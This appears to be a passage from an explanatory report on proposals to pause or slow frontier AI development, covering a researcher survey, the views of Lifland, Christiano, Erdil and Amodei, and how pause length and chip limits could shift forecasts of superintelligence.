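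*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

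Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on the need to "pace the frontier". According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay describes what AI legislation should include and which steps Anthropic has already taken voluntarily. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so voluntary steps might not delay superintelligence much unless other companies do the same.

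The length of the delay also depends on what slows down. A two-year pause in training would move a forecast of 2028 to about 2030. If chips kept improving during the pause, developers could use the better hardware to make up some of the lost time afterward. A treaty that also limited chips could cause a much longer delay.

Superintelligence could come later if enough voters and governments are persuaded that there is a lot of room above human level. Someone who expects AI to go far beyond the standard of a very good scientist has more reason to support a pause than someone who expects it to level off there.
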